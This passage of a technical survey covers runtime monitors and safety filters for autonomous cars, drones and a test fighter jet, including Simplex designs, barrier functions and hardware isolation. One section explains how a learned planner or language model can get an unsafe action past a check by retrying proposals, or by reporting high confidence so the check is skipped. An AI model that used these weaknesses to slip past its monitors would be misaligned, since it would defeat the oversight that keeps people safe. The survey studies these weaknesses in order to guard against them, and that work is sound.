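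*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) compares two networks. One had a small bias on one side of the centerline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. The aircraft steered satisfactorily with either network because the controller tolerated these errors. A monitor that raised an alarm for each wrong estimate would have interrupted many safe runs.

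The first network was better overall but failed when dirt on the camera lens covered certain parts of the image. The second was less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt. He and Schumann therefore let the monitor detect dirt in those places and switch to the second network. If neither network is suitable, the monitor switches to a verified fallback, and the earlier study suggests stopping the aircraft and calling a remote operator.

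One example rule prevents rapid switching by requiring the image to be blurred for ten seconds before the monitor changes networks. At 5 m/s, the aircraft rolls 50 metres in that time with the less suitable network in control, so a separate rule has to cover immediate danger. The study describes the design and simulations but gives no rate of missed hazards or false alarms for the monitor. Its most useful contribution is the method of finding thresholds from the behaviour of the whole aircraft instead of the network's accuracy alone.

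### Perception Simplex

A second detector gives stronger protection if it works on different principles. Perception Simplex applies the Simplex pattern to perception. A learned system drives the car, and a simpler detector checks whether that system has missed an obstacle. This detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and has no learned component.

Learned perception can be checked without an exact specification because avoiding a collision requires less information than driving does. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a car can avoid obstacles if it knows which areas they occupy, without knowing what they are. A planner needs to distinguish a cyclist from a traffic cone to predict what each will do, but braking doesn't require that distinction. The detector must never place an obstacle much farther away than it is, though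 placing it too close only causes unnecessary braking.

#### Why tall obstacles cannot escape detection

The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers and measures one distance with each. An existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, works upwards from the lowest beam and calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is close to 0 degrees. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

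Suppose two neighbouring beams hit the vertical back of a car. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the car has some slope *s*, in degrees, so the slope changes by *s*. The line between the two points on the car is vertical, so the next change is 90 − *s*. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold of 10. The algorithm therefore always detects the car.

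An obstacle is therefore certain to be detected if it is tall enough for two beams to hit it. The beams spread out with distance. If 64 beams cover 20 degrees evenly, the gap between neighbours is about 14 cm at 25 metres and 28 cm at 50 metres, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. The exact minimum height rises in steps, and Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above the steps to obtain a simple rule. An obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is always detected if

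*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and its position on the car. They extend the proof to sloping surfaces, hills, measurement noise and obstacles with a gap underneath.

#### From height to speed

Regulators or designers first choose the lowest obstacle the car must avoid. Solving the rule for *x* gives the greatest distance at which detection is certain, and subtracting a safety margin leaves the stopping distance *D*. If the car brakes at *a* after a delay *L*, it needs *vL* + *v*²/2*a* metres to stop from speed *v*. Setting this equal to *D* gives the highest safe speed:

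*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

Bansal and colleagues chose a height of 0.75 metres to represent the back of a sedan. With their simulated lidar, a braking deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, they obtained a speed of 17.71 m/s, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The first row of the table gives their result, and the other rows apply the same formula to different conditions.

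| Stopping distance available | Braking | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| 21 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.3 s | 15.7 m/s (56 km/h) |
| 21 m | 4 m/s² | 0.3 s | 11.8 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 75 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.3 s | 31.4 m/s (113 km/h) |

The published delay is optimistic, because the lidar detector alone took up to 38 milliseconds in the same study and brakes also need time to respond. A better lidar makes far more difference than the delay does. For the sensor on Waymo's cars, the minimum detectable height stayed below half a metre out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres, which would allow motorway speeds on a dry road.

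#### Tests

The researchers tried the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. An automatic comparison showed that it had found 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, and listed the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two parts. They concluded that the detector had missed no obstacles. This is encouraging, but the frames are not independent, since the same car appears in many of them, and the people who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the system.

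In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle from various distances and speeds. In a third of them, the researchers deleted the vehicle from the learned system's output. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment. Above that speed, collisions were more frequent, as the formula predicts.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same detection guarantee for air taxis descending to land.

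#### What the guarantee excludes

The speed limit protects against stationary obstacles and those moving away. A pedestrian who steps in front of the car can still be too close for it to stop. Someone lying on the road is lower than 0.75 metres, so the car would have to drive more slowly to be sure of stopping in time. Thin objects can fit between the beams, and at 75 metres an obstacle has to be about 18 cm wide to be detected. Objects very close to the car need additional sensors, because the algorithm assumes that the main lidar's lowest beam hits the road. If the beam hits a nearby obstacle instead, the algorithm treats that point as road.

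The proof also requires every laser beam that hits something solid to return a measurable signal. Very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces can violate this requirement, as can rain, smoke or a deliberate attack on the sensor. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A 100-metre range would shrink to one metre in dense fog, and the car would have to stop.

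The proof also does not cover false alarms. It covers the step that separates obstacles from the road but not the later steps that filter out false detections. In a simulated drive without injected faults, the safety layer caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed.

Perception Simplex corrects only failures to detect an obstacle. If a deer jumps into the road and the learned system misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the learned system detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car will then hit it. The researchers chose this because hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the safety layer's detector cannot make that decision without being able to tell a deer from a car.

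## Keeping performance high while the processor guards the limits

Perception Simplex needs extra braking to keep its guarantee, and most on-line processors reduce performance in some similar way. Engineers who say that such a processor improves performance can mean three different things. First, it may permit a fast controller that nobody could approve on its own, so that the delivery drone can fly with its learned planner instead of a slow verified one. A fair test of this claim compares the guarded drone with the backup function flying alone. Second, the processor may intervene less harshly than an abrupt switch would, for example by slowing the drone near the airport instead of stopping it. The fair comparison is then with the abrupt switch. Third, developers may use the record of interventions to improve the primary function. To check this, they have to test the primary function before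 and after the changes, with the processor removed.

### Correcting a command as little as possible

A switch can leave the primary function alone until the system reaches the edge of the recoverable set. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) calls this design a least restrictive filter. It rarely interferes, but when it does, a drone goes straight from no correction to full braking.

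A control barrier function spreads the correction out. Designers choose a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere, so *h* measures the safety margin. The filter then accepts only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one must shrink slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. In the worst case the margin follows *h*(0)e<sup>−γ*t*</sup>, which never reaches zero.

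Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the primary function's command. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) turned this choice into a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints that a computer can solve again for each command. It demonstrated the method on lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, where the car holds its set speed only while it is far enough from the car ahead.

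Suppose the delivery drone flies straight at the airport boundary. Let *d* be its distance, *v* its speed, *a* its acceleration towards the boundary and *b* its strongest braking, 3 m/s². The distance alone is a poor choice for *h*. The condition would then be *v* ≤ γ*d*, and a fast drone may be unable to brake as quickly as this limit falls. Subtracting the stopping distance solves the problem:

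*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*.

The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *a*, so *h* changes at rate −*v* − *va*/*b*. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for *a* gives

*a* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

The filter passes the planner's acceleration if it is below this limit, and otherwise uses the limit. At *h* = 0 the limit is −*b*, so the filter never commands more braking than the drone can produce. The table gives the limits for a drone that is still flying at 15 m/s, with a stopping distance of 37.5 m.

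| Distance | Margin *h* | Limit for γ = 0.5 | Limit for γ = 1 | Limit for γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5 m | 30 m | 0 m/s² | +3 m/s² | +9 m/s² |
| 52.5 m | 15 m | −1.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 45 m | 7.5 m | −2.25 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 0 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the drone may accelerate at 67.5 m. At 52.5 m it may only hold its speed, and at 45 m it must brake at half strength. A very large γ turns the filter back into a switch at 37.5 m, while a small one slows the drone long before necessary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar setting, *s*, for filters that work in discrete steps. It limits the fraction of the margin that the system may lose in one step, so *s* = 1 permits any safe command and a value near 0 gives early, gentle interventions. No setting is right for every vehicle.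 The formula assumes that the motors respond at once, so designers have to allow for delay.

Few robots have such a simple formula for the distance they need. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained neural networks to estimate it. As in the drone example, the margin is a distance minus a correction for the robot's motion. The network learns only the correction, which can never be negative, so even a very inaccurate network cannot label the inside of a detected obstacle as safe. But the network can underestimate the correction, and then the robot may approach the obstacle too fast to stop.

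Choosing the closest safe command can also trap a robot, as *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes. If the robot's goal lies behind a long wall, the filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall, so the robot slides along to the point nearest the goal and stays there. It remains within its safety limits, but only a planner that looks further ahead can get it moving again.

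Other designs change when the filter acts or what it minimizes. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) fades out the barrier condition when the system is far from any limit, which avoids needless corrections. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) allows objectives other than the distance from the desired command, so a designer could also penalize jerky motion.

### Guardrails on a fighter jet

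Engineers can compute the margin by simulation for an aircraft that can turn, climb and roll. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues did this in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) for the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight software. Their system, Guardrails, uses a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter as its backup manoeuvre.

From the aircraft's present state, the software simulates the backup for *T* seconds. It finds the smallest margin *h* to any limit along the simulated path. It also computes *h*<sub>b</sub>, which is zero or positive if the path ends in a set of states that the backup never leaves. In this case, that means the aircraft has completed the turn. The overall margin is the smaller of the two values:

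*h*<sub>I</sub> = min ( *h*<sub>b</sub>(*T*), min<sub>0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T*</sub> *h*(*t*) ).

The safe set contains every state with *h*<sub>I</sub> ≥ 0, because from there the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely.

A standard barrier filter would also need to know how *h*<sub>I</sub> changes with each of the eight variables in the aircraft model, which takes far more computation. Guardrails needs only the value of *h*<sub>I</sub>, because it blends two commands:

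*u* = (1 − λ) *u*<sub>pilot</sub> + λ *u*<sub>backup</sub>, with λ = e<sup>−β max(0, *h*<sub>I</sub>)</sup>.

Deep inside the safe set, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace, while the backup commands 10 degrees per second the other way. At λ = 0.5 the aircraft still rolls towards the airspace at 5 degrees per second, and at λ = 0.8 it rolls away at 4 degrees per second. The constant β determines how early this blending becomes noticeable.

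*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) had already proposed weighted mixtures of the two controllers' commands. The ordinary Simplex switch is the special case where all the weight jumps from one controller to the other. Mixing a safe command with an unsafe one does not necessarily produce a safe command. Guardrails can be proven safe because λ, the backup's weight, reaches exactly 1 at the edge of the safe set, so the backup alone is in control there.

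#### The flight tests

The team flew the tests with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. VISTA can fly under the control of AI software, but in these tests a human pilot flew it and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights.

For the altitude test, the engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot never lost control completely, and λ fell quickly whenever the pilot turned away from a limit.

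Another test used a geofence, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll the aircraft across the boundary, while Guardrails, with λ close to 1, kept it flying parallel. In a later test with a geofence, an altitude floor and a limit of 4 g, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or 3.9 g, just under the limit.

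Guardrails kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load overshot these limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the model. Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a success rate of 100%. Overshoots this small are harmless when the limit protects a pilot's comfort. If the limit were the load at which a wing breaks, designers would have to set the command limit below that load.

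Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down for almost a minute. The backup pushed it away from the limit, λ fell, and the pilot pushed it back. A steeper blending function would reduce this motion but take more control away from the pilot, which the team did not want. The guardrails also activated quite far from the floor, so the pilot lost some usable airspace.

In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The model used to compute the safe set left out changes in airspeed, and the team suggests preventing the speed loss with additional limits on pitch and angle of attack. A filter of this kind can keep the aircraft within every limit in its software while moving it towards a limit that its designers did not include.

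The flights show that the method works on a full-size jet with a hostile pilot, but fourteen successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost one in five. The team did not fly the same tests with an abrupt switch, so the flights do not measure how much smoother blending is than an abrupt switch.

### Letting the checker use learned information

A checker with better information can avoid some interventions. The verified lidar detector in Perception Simplex cannot tell one lane from another, so if the learned system misses a car parked beside the lane, the safety layer may brake needlessly. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues let the learned driving system and the safety layer exchange information.

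When a car's learned planner proposes an action that fails the check, the safety layer first sends the planner the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new proposal. If the new proposal passes, the car carries it out; otherwise, the safety layer brakes. Under the first theorem, the resulting action is always safe if the check never passes an unsafe action and the safety layer always has a safe one available. The theorem does not cover the time replanning takes. A car at 15 m/s travels 3 m while its planner takes 0.2 s to produce a new proposal, so designers have to include that delay in the switching rule.

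The learned system, in turn, sends the safety layer the lane boundaries it has detected. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

To find out which learned outputs the safety layer may use, Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a network of functions, with arrows showing where faults can spread. By the second theorem, the layer may use lane detection because no path of arrows connects it with obstacle detection. A missed obstacle is therefore harmless as long as the lanes are detected correctly. By the fourth theorem, the layer may not use anything upstream of obstacle detection, such as a shared preprocessing step, because one fault there could disable both the learned detector and its checker. The design also excludes outputs downstream of obstacle detection,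 because using them would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

The third theorem covers the case where lane detection and obstacle detection are both wrong. Suppose a lane fault spoils the driving command with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle spoils it with probability 0.5, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. The formulas give a failure probability of 0.2 for Perception Simplex, 0.4 for Synergistic Simplex and 0.6 without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk of Synergistic Simplex marginal, but in this example it is twice as likely to fail as Perception Simplex.

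#### Testing the assumptions

Like Perception Simplex, the design protects only against obstacles that stand still or move away. This restriction matters more here because the car no longer brakes for objects in the next lane, so if a pedestrian steps out from there, the car will be travelling faster than it would have been under Perception Simplex.

Synergistic Simplex also needs lane detection to be correct. If a brief error makes a stopped car appear to be in the next lane, and the learned system has missed that car, Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle, while Perception Simplex would brake. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway, because it could drift into oncoming traffic, but a brief error need not make the car leave its lane.

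The weakest assumption is that the lane and obstacle outputs are independent. In the tests, both came from TransFuser++, a single network that processes camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds into the other, which satisfies the theorem's definition, but glare on the camera could corrupt both. If each output is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong once in a million. If half the obstacle errors have a cause that also spoils lane detection, both are wrong once in 2,000. The theorem's guarantee does not cover this case, and nobody has measured how often it occurs.

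#### What the simulations measured

Bansal and colleagues ran their tests in the driving simulator CARLA, in clear daylight with no other traffic. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex completed one of ten runs and the new design completed seven. The obstacle was never in the unguarded network's way, so it completed all ten, in about 10.5 seconds instead of 15. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unguarded network crashed every time. Both guarded designs stopped every time, which ended the run.

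The improvement is probably real, but with only ten runs of one scenario, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the requests for new proposals with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. That planner completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Success depended on whether it began to change lanes before it reached the braking zone. Bansal and colleagues give no figure for the same planner without the requests, and they have not tested both directions of the exchange in one system.

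### Giving control back

An intervention lowers performance more the longer the backup stays in control. In the original Simplex design, the primary function stayed disabled until a person switched it back on (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). If the system returns control automatically, it needs a safeguard against switching rapidly between the two.

One solution is to leave a gap between the threshold for taking control from the primary function and the threshold for returning it. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over when the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which gives the primary function at least 0.4 seconds before another takeover. For an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's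 insulin, they instead simulated the primary function for a short period and returned control only if it triggered no takeover in that time.

A system can also wait for a fixed time before returning control to a learned controller. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), the risk must first have been acceptable for *T* seconds, and the paper proves that its convergence result still holds with this condition.

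Phan and colleagues point out that the rule for returning control does not affect safety, because the takeover check is active again as soon as the primary function resumes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, however, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) found that the rule can greatly affect a delivery robot's performance. The robot must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a sidewalk 2 m wide. A learned controller may drive it at up to 1 m/s, and a simple backup at up to 0.5 m/s.

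The researchers simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states, on 100 random paths each. Within the region where they trusted the backup, it took at most 12.45 seconds to settle on the path, so they required it to keep control for at least that long. The table gives results from 30 simulated runs per controller on a 70-metre track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Average speed | Largest distance from the path |
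|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.73 m/s | 1.38 m |
| Backup alone | 0.49 m/s | 0.54 m |
| Learned controller with backup | 0.49 m/s | 0.71 m |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit | 0.95 m/s | 0.73 m |

The backup kept the learned controller within the 1-metre limit, but on the track with corners the guarded robot was no faster than the backup alone. The backup probably kept control until shortly before the next corner, because the robot travels about 6 m in 12.45 seconds at 0.5 m/s and the straight sections are only 7.5 to 10 m long. On a gently curving track, the guarded robot was 9% faster than the backup. Regulated Pure Pursuit, a standard controller with no learned component, was almost twice as fast on the track with corners and stayed within the limit, although nobody had analysed it as thoroughly as the backup.

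Jäger and colleagues blame the long wait and the cautious takeover threshold. They suggest limiting the average time between switches instead of each interval, so some returns could happen sooner. They also tested a learned controller whose training they had cut short. It strayed 2.75 m from the path on its own and 0.94 m with the backup. The 0.94 m is within the limit but well above the 0.68 m they had predicted, because the random paths in their analysis did not include such sharp corners.

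### Learning from interventions

Phan and colleagues also use each takeover to improve the primary function. While the backup drives, the neural network runs in shadow mode, computing commands that don't reach the motors. Software simulates one step with each command, penalizes it heavily if it would take the system out of the recoverable set, and otherwise scores its performance. The network then trains on these scores rather than on the backup's commands, because copying those could make it as slow as the backup.

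The backup took over on 456 of the rover's 10,000 simulated trips and was in control for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one training update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its guard from 1,000 starting points. The number of trips that would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because few of them involved situations where the network failed.

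The artificial pancreas improved even more. Its network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But the researchers had deliberately undertrained the network, which left a lot of room for improvement. They also trained and tested the rover in the same field of obstacles, so it may partly have learned that particular field.

Another experiment compared two ways of training a neural network to control an inverted pendulum. In one, a filter replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own unrecoverable command. When tested without a filter, the networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while the penalized networks never produced one. A network can therefore come to depend on a filter that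 corrects its mistakes during training without penalizing them.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors training the network on the action the backup carried out, paired with a score for the result. This needs no simulation, and so no model of the system, but it gives the network less direct information about what its own commands would have done.

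Retraining during operation also makes earlier test evidence out of date. In Gao and colleagues' approach for robots, developers validate new network weights before releasing them, and robots do not automatically start running a released version. A fleet operator could similarly collect examples from every takeover without letting each vehicle change its own software.

### Safe commands that ruin the mission

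A car can avoid every collision and still fail to do its job, for example by skipping a required stop, entering a restricted area or using too much fuel to reach its destination. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* checks for these failures, as well as collisions, by predicting several steps ahead before the car carries out a command.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in a highway simulator with deliberately faulty mission commands, running 108 trials per method. The share of successful missions rose from 44% to 73%, and the share of runs that violated a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. An ordinary Simplex monitor left the success rate at 44% and detected none of the mission faults. In a smaller test with a learned controller, success rose from 28% to 75%.

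The monitor has to look far enough ahead. When it predicted only one step ahead, it succeeded in 52% of runs and used the fallback about 17 times per run, because it detected problems too late. With four steps, it succeeded in 72% of runs and used the fallback about five times per run. Looking eight steps ahead raised the success rate by only one more percentage point.

In runs without faults, the monitor also rejected 8% of acceptable commands at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight, which is too irregular to show a trend. All the success rates in this part of the study are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each is based on only a few runs.

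The fallback had taken over in all 30 runs where the mission still failed. In 24 of them the car also violated a basic safety limit, and most failures occurred in dense traffic. The fallback only keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. A fallback that could plan a new route would probably help more than a better monitor.

### Planners that try until something passes

Synergistic Simplex allows its planner only one new proposal. Other systems let a learned planner or a language model submit proposals until one passes, which keeps the primary function in control more often. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proved that these repeated attempts can defeat a check that works well on single proposals.

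Suppose that every proposal is unsafe and that the check wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a check has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. The risk grows even if the planner isn't looking for weaknesses in the check, because it keeps submitting different proposals. If the check fails on either all of the proposals or none, repetition adds no risk. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, so the probabilities add up and an unsafe proposal is certain to pass within 20 attempts. A simple precaution is to limit the number of attempts and divide the permitted error among them. For example, ten attempts with an error rate of 0.5%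 each have a total risk of at most 5%.

Wan and colleagues propose a more general solution. The monitor first computes a set of permitted actions, then accepts only proposals from this set. If the drone's monitor estimates with 99% confidence that the boundary is between 50 and 56 m away, it permits only accelerations that are safe at 50 m. Even if the planner submits a thousand proposals at that moment, an unsafe one can pass only if the true distance is below 50 m, and repeated attempts do not make that more likely. Barrier filters already work this way when the state is known exactly, because the barrier condition defines a set of permitted commands.

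The probability that the set of actions the check accepts contains an unsafe one is the highest probability with which any planner can get an unsafe action past the check. Replacing or retraining the planner does not change this limit, and a poor planner only causes more rejections and more use of the backup.

The confidence has to apply to all the measured quantities together. With 13 independent variables and 95% confidence in each, all 13 are within their ranges only 51% of the time. The monitor also needs a guarantee that covers all moments of a flight together.

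Some uncertainty remains however the monitor chooses its set. Suppose a car's sensors can barely distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block, and driving on is safe only for the box. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the probability of permitting the car to drive on when the object is a block, β is the probability of stopping it for a box, and δ measures how different the two objects look to the sensors, from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.1 and the car must drive on for at least 90% of boxes, it will also drive into at least 80% of blocks. The car can avoid this choice by steering around the object, which is safe in both cases, or by handing over to the backup.

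The guarantee also requires that every command from the planner to the motors pass through the check. Skipping the check whenever the planner reports high confidence would break the guarantee, because a faulty planner can report high confidence every time.

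## Building the processor so that it fails separately

A monitor that checks every command protects a vehicle only while the monitor's own computer works. If one fault makes the primary function dangerous and also stops the monitor, the vehicle is unprotected. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits how much a second computer can help. As with the lane and obstacle errors in Synergistic Simplex, shared causes can make joint failures far more frequent than they would be if the computers failed independently. Removing these shared causes therefore usually improves safety more than making either computer better.

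### Four places for the monitor

A monitor needs no extra hardware if it runs on the processor that already runs the primary function. *Tiny Drone, Tiny Resources* (2025) describes RTLola monitors on the Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone whose flight controller and monitor share 92 kilobytes of working memory. Such a monitor can detect a bad command or a broken sensor without adding weight. But it stops when the processor crashes, and without memory protection, a bug in the flight controller can overwrite the monitor's data.

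A hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, isolates programs that share a chip by dividing its cores, memory and devices among separate virtual machines. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used a hypervisor to balance an inverted pendulum. A neural network ran under Linux on three cores, while the monitor and backup ran on the fourth under a small real-time operating system. Only the fourth core could reach the angle sensors and the motor. The hypervisor can also reserve memory bandwidth and divide the cache so that a busy neural network does not slow the monitor down.

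A partition survives a crash or a break-in on the Linux side, but not a failure of the chip, its power supply or the hypervisor. Partitioning also requires specialist knowledge and tools. Partitions can share software, too. In a second experiment, with a rover, both sides ran the same version of Ubuntu Linux and the same robot software, although the monitor's copy of Linux was stripped down. A bug in the shared code could affect both sides. The network and the monitor also used the same lidar.

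A separate chip, like the Munich Supervisor for self-driving cars, keeps working when the main computer crashes or overheats. If it has its own power supply, it also survives a power failure. Nesti and colleagues point out that duplicate hardware suits small vehicles poorly because it adds size, weight and power consumption. Sending data between the chips also takes time. Even on a separate chip, a monitor that receives its list of obstacles from the main computer depends on that computer's perception.

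The most complete separation gives the monitor its own sensors, power and access to the actuators. For the delivery drone beside the airport, this could mean a second satellite receiver, a small extra battery and a line to the motors that the main computer cannot block. The drone would then survive most single faults, including a bad position reading. This is the most expensive choice, and each added part can fail and cause a needless landing. Lightning, or an error in a map that both computers use, could still make both fail together.

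### Lockstep, heartbeats and self-tests

In a lockstep pair, two identical processor cores run the same program on the same inputs while a small circuit compares their outputs. If radiation flips a bit in one core and the error reaches the output, the circuit raises an alarm. Many designs run one core a cycle or two behind the other, so that a dip in voltage does not disturb both at the same step. The pair needs a second core and the power to run it. Comparing outputs can reveal an error but cannot show which core is right, so the pair has to hand over to a backup or restart.

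Lockstep does not detect a programming error, because both cores carry out the same wrong instruction and their outputs agree. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 for a similar reason. Its active navigation unit and the spare ran identical software, and both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other when a number grew too large for the space the program gave it. A monitor with a different, simpler program offers better protection. But if the monitor and the planner use the same wrong braking figure, both will still fail.

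A heartbeat watchdog detects a processor that has stopped or become stuck. The processor must send a signal at regular intervals to a timer with its own clock. If the signal is late, the timer restarts the processor or activates the backup. The heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is still running, so engineers usually send it only after every essential task has reported that it finished. The monitor needs a heartbeat too. One safe arrangement keeps the primary function connected to the motors only while the monitor keeps sending a permission signal. If the monitor stops, the backup takes over, rather than the primary function continuing unmonitored.

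Backups also need testing, because a fault in a part that rarely acts can stay hidden for months. Suppose a backup brake breaks once every 10,000 hours on average. With a test every 30 days, a fault stays hidden for about 360 hours on average, so the brake is out of order 3.6% of the time. With a daily test, that share falls to 0.12%.

In *On-line Testing for Autonomous Systems driven by RISC-V Processor Design Verification*, Ruospo, Cantoro and colleagues compared ways to test the processor itself. Built-in test circuits find a very high share of faults when the system starts up or shuts down, but they are costly. Test programs need only some storage and can run during operation, preferably when the processor is idle. They must not change working memory or control registers, or cause interrupts. Each program saves the processor's state, runs a series of instructions, condenses the results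 into a signature and restores the state. On a processor for tiny drones, these programs found 92% of the relevant faults in the multiplier and about 80% in a unit that controls loops.

Ruospo and colleagues first removed about 47% of the processor's possible faults as irrelevant because they could not affect the drone's navigation software. These included 99% of the faults in the memory protection unit, which the software never used. Those faults would matter if a developer later used that unit to isolate a monitor, so the excluded faults need to be reanalyzed after every such change.

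### Observing without disturbing

A monitor that reads a program's internal values can change the program's behaviour. Software instrumentation adds instructions that report what the program is doing. It can observe any variable and needs no new hardware, but it takes processor time. Seo and Kurdahi (2019), in *Efficient Tracing Methodology Using Automata Processor*, warn that this can disrupt scheduling and response times. Removing the instructions before release changes the timing again, so the released program differs slightly from the one the engineers tested. Hoppe (2021), in *Real-Time Trace Decoding and Monitoring for Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, cites studies in which software checks added so much overhead that they barely improved reliability.

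Passive tracing avoids the overhead. Many processors have a debugging interface that can report the instructions they execute without slowing them down. But getting this information off the chip is difficult. Fogarty (2013), in *Utilizing multicore architectures to enhance software verification in real-time embedded systems*, explains that engineers lost access to many internal signals as manufacturers combined more parts on one chip, and proposes using a second processor on the same chip to do the monitoring. By Seo and Kurdahi's count, a single core at a modest 100 MHz produces 12.8 gigabytes of trace data every second, so their hardware keeps only selected events, such as a write to a particular memory address. It detected all 4,000 failures they injected into a pacemaker application.

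Hoppe's trace checker compares the order of executed instructions with a map of permitted jumps, much as the watchdogs of the 1980s did, but without inserting instructions into the program. It caught every jump to a wrong destination and 98% of the faults injected into program files. Like the earlier watchdogs, it checks only that the program runs as written.

Hoppe built the checker in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The checker used 2.4% of the chip. An FPGA can evaluate many rules in parallel without taking time from the main processor, but its space is limited. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) reports that rules covering 1,000 control cycles used 5% of the hardware and rules covering 10,000 used 13%. The link to the processor also limits how much a monitor can observe, even when both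 are on one chip, according to *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026). Designers can reduce the traffic by monitoring only what passes over the system bus, but the monitor then misses values that stay inside the processor. A monitor made from standard cells, a chip foundry's ready-made circuit layouts, runs faster than one in an FPGA and uses less power and space.

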